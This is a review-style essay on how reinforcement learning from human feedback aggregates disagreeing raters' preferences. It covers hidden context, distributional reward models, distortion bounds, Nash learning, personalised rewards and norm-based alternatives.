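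Asking raters for scores would work in principle, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary least-squares fit to people's utilities recovers the average. But raters would have to report those utilities accurately and on a common scale, and the person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 shows how hard that is. Averaging is also risky because it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

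### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer for half of the comparisons and judged which answer was less harmful for the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts to check how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

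| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model almost never favoured the harmful response, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. The combined model learned a compromise and still favoured the harmful response in a quarter of cases.

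The hidden context here was which of two sets of instructions the raters followed, not what kind of people they were. In the original data, the prompts mostly revealed which instructions applied, and the reward models adapted to them, so the researchers hid the context by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instructions. Even when GPT-3.5 used the same instructions as the human raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so the relabelling probably added noise as well. The experiment shows that hidden instructions can make a reward model favour harmful responses, but it doesn't establish that they caused the weaknesses of any deployed chatbot.

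Distributional preference learning (DPL), a proposed remedy, gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training raises the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer.

To measure hidden context in a whole data set, they use

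r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within outputs)

An r² near 1 means that the outputs themselves explain almost all the variation in scores, and a low r² suggests hidden context. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together. With the ten-score version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the result for mixed instructions in the first version but for harmlessness alone in the second, r² values are only informative when compared within the same version.

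DPL also allows cautious scoring, in which the researchers replaced an output's mean score with the score it has a 99% chance of exceeding. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because the two sets of instructions disagree about it, while a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the safe answer wins on cautious score, −0.2 to −1.5. The ten-score model scored the harmful response higher in 13.4% of cases with cautious scoring, down from 32.1% with the mean. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the standard model's. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these scores.

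Cautious scoring is appropriate when helpfulness and safety conflict, but it could hurt a minority with unusual needs. Mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to most users, so cautious scoring would lead the system to reject it even if the true utilities were available. DPL doesn't have access to those utilities, because it learns from the same comparisons as the standard method. If raters split evenly between two answers, the mean-and-variance version infers equal means, but any variances fit that split equally well, so it has to infer them from comparisons with other answers.

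### A test on real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute disputes between real raters mostly to taste, tested whether reward models can detect them. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each. For models that give each answer a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign that raters would strongly disagree. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair is ranked as more disputed than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

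Models with a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. This included models trained on every rater's label, not just the majority's. The models favored one response about as strongly in pairs that divided raters as in pairs where raters agreed.

The original DPL loss did a little better at detection, scoring 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. But it correctly predicted which answer raters preferred only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for the best ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Zhang and colleagues then changed the loss to account for ties and for whether a preference was slight or strong, and to let the scores of similar answers vary together. These changes raised the detection scores to 0.615 and 0.582 and accuracy to 66% and 68%.

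The improvement on HelpSteer2 is too small to mean much, since strongly disputed pairs make up only about 15% of that data set. Even a score of 0.615 indicates weak detection. But the revised loss recovered the lost accuracy partly by using how strongly each rater preferred the answer and whether they had a preference at all, which a click alone doesn't record.

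## If raters share no single reward, what should training aim at?

Even if a reward model could detect every disagreement between raters, developers would still have to decide how a chatbot should respond in those cases. Researchers have defended five broad approaches, which differ on whether a true reward exists and, if so, whose it is.

### Keep one reward as a working summary

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still makes the standard assumption that the reward is "fixed but unknown to the learner". Developers who don't believe this can treat the reward as a summary score instead.

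In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert contrasts asking who the US president is, which has a right answer, with asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, which doesn't. Lambert says that RLHF in practice mostly aims at "empirical alignment", meaning better performance on specific skills, rather than matching anyone's values. The summary of the chapter by Manning, the book's publisher, concludes that RLHF will never be fully solved but is useful for "more tractable problems of style and performance".

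The case for pooling raters' judgments is convincing when one answer is better for nearly everyone, because pooling then mostly removes mistakes. Some comparisons don't need a rater. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes pairs of poems written for a prompt that asks for every sentence to start with "g", so the poem that follows the rule wins.

Style is a poor example of common ground, since length and formatting were among the most frequent causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. A better defence is that mistakes about style are easy for users to correct. A user who dislikes long answers can ask for short ones, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask the chatbot to mention it.

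It is hard to tell how much current training relies on pooled human comparisons. Anthropic reported in 2026 that standard chat-based RLHF data made up "the vast majority" of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless. That data had been enough for chat but not for agents that use tools. RLHF data can include both human and AI judgements, and Lambert says the balance between them in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

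Other developers collect no new comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model to score answers. It takes prompts from HH-RLHF but doesn't train on the dataset's human labels. It also penalizes length, so the reward model isn't the only influence on style.

### Aim for the highest average utility

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that users fall into types, each with its own true reward. They argue that a chatbot that must treat everyone alike should maximise the average of these rewards.

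Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons can reveal how much more each type of user values one answer than another, but not how well off each type is overall. Suppose one type values answer A 2 points above B, and an equally common type values B 1 point above A. A rule that favours the worse-off type picks A if the first type is much worse off with either answer, and B if the second type is, so it requires information that comparisons can't provide. The average favours A by half a point in both cases. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards can rank answers using the gaps alone. They consider equal weight for each user the natural choice.

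This shows that the average is the most practical target for comparison data, but not that it is the fairest. A developer who cares most about the worst-off users could collect other kinds of data.

Even in simple cases, standard training can fail to rank the options with the highest average value first. In one example, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones are worth 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative, so a reward model ranks them first.

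The reward model's seemingly tiny error has a large effect. With a weak penalty (τ = 0.1) and a chatbot that initially uses each length equally often, maximising average utility would make short summaries 28 times as common as medium ones. Standard RLHF would make medium ones about 14% more common than short ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that anonymous comparisons don't generally reveal raters' average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction. If every type of rater labels every comparison, a method that trains the chatbot directly can find the right answer with enough data, but only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. Using those comparisons requires a separate reward model for each type.

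Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can reduce average utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Each user assigns answers utilities between 0 and 1. Each user's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, in which β multiplies the utility gap between two answers. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

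With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so in some population no method achieves more than about 39% of the best average utility, even with unlimited data.

In the proof, one valuable answer is hidden among many ordinary ones. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A is worth 0.20 on average and each other answer is worth 0.08. But at β = 5, A wins half its comparisons, because the minority almost always picks A and the majority only slightly favors the alternative. The other answers also split evenly against each other, so no method can identify A from the comparisons, and a guess among hundreds of answers will almost always miss it.

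The bound falls towards 1 as β approaches 0, so noisier raters give a better guarantee, because their mistakes reveal how much they care.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recovering this information by timing raters. It uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. Stronger preferences make the evidence build up faster, so choices tend to be quicker. Without the response times, this model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

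Echenique and colleagues' method counts a click for A as positive and a click for B as negative, then multiplies each by a weight that depends on the response time. For very fast clicks, the weight is roughly the threshold divided by the time, so a click made in half the time counts about twice as much. They prove that the average of these weighted clicks converges on the average utility gap between A and B, even if every rater is anonymous and clicks only once. In the college example, students who gain 20 units from reading about the Pell Grant should click much faster than users who lose 1, so their clicks could outweigh the majority's.

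The method worked on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Comparisons of chatbot answers are harder to time because raters have to read the answers first. Standard data sets for training chatbots don't include response times, though recording them would take little extra work.

The main objection to average utility is that it needs a common scale. These methods create one by assuming that all raters are equally noisy. Gölz and colleagues use the same β for every user, and Echenique and colleagues use the same threshold. If one rater picks A 99% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the second appears to care less under Bradley-Terry, but that rater may just be tired. With response times, a rater who rushes can look like one who cares deeply. The average may therefore give extra weight to steady or quick raters.

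### Train on win rates instead of scores

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Google DeepMind, uses a model that predicts how often raters prefer one answer to another, rather than one that gives each answer a reward. Two chatbots compete to produce the answer that raters would prefer. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, where neither chatbot can improve its chances by changing only its own answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this approximates a voting rule called a maximal lottery. The method doesn't assume that individual raters have true rewards or that the group has one.

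They illustrate the case for it with three people. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue. Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. To match these majorities, red would need a higher score than blue, blue than green, and green than red. No set of numbers can do that, although each person's ranking is consistent.

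A reward model scores the three colours in such a cycle equally, so chance variation in training could make the chatbot favour one. Under Nash learning, the chatbot would give each colour a third of the time. A chatbot that always answered "red" would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always answered "green", but no strategy beats the equal mixture more than half the time. Nash learning also avoids the Borda count's dependence on irrelevant options. In the earlier example where three of five people liked blue best, the chatbot would answer "blue" whether or not green was available.

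In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, a score can match the majority preference on every pair of answers if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings in a population produce a cycle. With at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

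That last result depends on how raters form their rankings. One version assumes that each rater is equally likely to hold any ranking. The more general version uses the Luce model, in which each rater draws a ranking at random and answers with larger weights tend to rank higher. The weights must stay within fixed limits.

All raters in the Luce model share the same weights. The chance that a rater puts A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. So the theorem applies even when everyone's judgements are noisy readings of one shared reward. The cycles appear because a fixed number of raters vote on more and more answers, many of them nearly tied. With a fixed set of answers that all have different weights, adding raters would make the cycles disappear. A cycle in a small panel's votes is therefore weak evidence that the raters lack a shared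 reward, though it would be much stronger evidence if it persisted as the panel grew.

Gölz and colleagues provide a better argument for Nash learning, which achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. For β = 5, the worst cases are:

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can move any distance from its starting point | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | 2.53 |
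| Chatbot must stay near its starting point | Grows exponentially with β | 2.53 |
| Choice of one answer affects which answer it is compared with | No finite limit | 2.53 |

A simplified version of their proof shows why keeping a chatbot close to its starting behaviour hurts RLHF. Suppose 97% of users value answers A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, while 3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. Against C, B wins 3.6% of comparisons and A wins 3.2%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. If the chatbot almost never produces C and must stay close to that behaviour, RLHF pushes it towards B, even though users value B at 0.03 on average and A at 0.19. Nash learning compares the answers that the chatbot can give, so it favours A, which wins 71% of comparisons with B.

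This failure can happen only if the training comparisons differ sharply from the chatbot's usual answers. The more optimistic result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* rules out such comparisons.

Nash learning still follows the majority. If 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, a chatbot trained this way never mentions the grant. Liu, Long and colleagues find that the method gives varied answers only when no answer beats all the others. In one of their examples, the chatbot gives only one answer, even though that answer wins just 51% to 53% of its comparisons with each of three others. The method can preserve minority views when majorities conflict, but not when the minority consistently loses.

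### Learn a reward for each person or group

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooling raters' preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a pooled reward favours directness for everyone. A chatbot that knew which style its user preferred could satisfy both groups. On this view, each person may have their own reward even if people don't share one.

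Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example of how much users can gain when a chatbot knows their type. Two equally common types of user prefer different answers, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can deliver an average value of only 0.5, while one that knows each user's type can deliver 1.

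Learning a separate reward for everyone takes a lot of data, so Brodkey and colleagues developed a method for groups that may overlap. It uses one comparison from each user and that user's known group memberships. It aims for a chatbot that no fixed mixture of answers beats by much within any group. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed mixture (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78% under Nash learning (1.28).

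Both figures are far better than the worst-case bound of 2.53. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership doesn't predict preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a chatbot that treats everyone alike. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the chatbot is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Personalisation deals with disagreement between people, but not with inconsistency within each person. If that inconsistency comes from occasional slips, collecting more choices from the same person will help. In the small three-day retest, people repeated 68% of their choices. If choices are independent and equally reliable, one choice matches a person's usual preference 80% of the time, and the majority of three matches it 90% of the time. But a personal reward model may have only a handful of choices to average over, whereas a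 pooled one can average over thousands of people.

If preferences depend on the situation, a personal reward model has the same problem as a pooled one. Someone may want a short answer at work and a long one at home. Unless the model's input identifies the situation, it will rank answers by their win rate across both situations. Gârbacea accepts that no fixed model can capture such changes, and proposes systems that track immediate context, temporary goals and long-term traits. She writes that the key challenge is "to distinguish stable signal from transient noise".

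Personalisation cannot help when ratings reflect non-attitudes, because a personal model fitted to them learns only noise. When preferences are constructed, the chatbot's answers may also influence the preferences it later learns. Gârbacea acknowledges related risks of manipulation, filter bubbles and locking in people's current values.

She proposes personalisation within universal safety limits. This is sensible, because one user's satisfaction is little evidence of whether other people are harmed. But somebody still has to set those limits for users who disagree about them, so personalisation can't entirely replace a shared standard.

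### Start from norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that training should not start from preferences. They say people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which can't be measured on a common scale. Preferences also change, so it is unclear whether an AI system should serve a person's earlier or later ones. They consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, but not for a general assistant.

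"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and systems in other roles would have other standards. On this view, the standard for training comes from people's agreement, and there is no hidden true reward to discover.

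This separates what a rater likes from how the rater thinks an assistant should behave, which a single click can mix together. A rater may enjoy flattery and still think that a good assistant shouldn't flatter its users. People with opposed values may also agree on a norm. For example, supporters of rival parties might both accept a chatbot that campaigns for neither. Such agreement seems a more realistic goal than finding a political answer that both sides would rate highly.

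The main objection to aiming at norms people could agree on is that someone must still judge which norms those are. If every affected person has to agree, one person can block any norm, and if only reasonable people have to, someone must decide who counts as reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should count and favour methods based on agreement, but people would still dispute who takes part.

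Applying an agreed norm also takes judgement, and raters who agree on what to judge can still judge it inconsistently. Everyone might accept that a chatbot should refuse harmful requests, but the PluriHarms raters sometimes gave very different harm scores to two versions of the same request.

Companies already write norms for their systems. Lambert points out that OpenAI gave raters in Ouyang and colleagues' project pages of guidance on helpful, truthful and harmless answers. He adds that outsiders can't check whether commercial models follow such instructions, because companies keep their RLHF data and methods private. Anthropic describes the further training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. A public document lets people criticise the norms directly, which they can't do with a reward model's scores.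 But writing a constitution doesn't by itself give a company the agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for.
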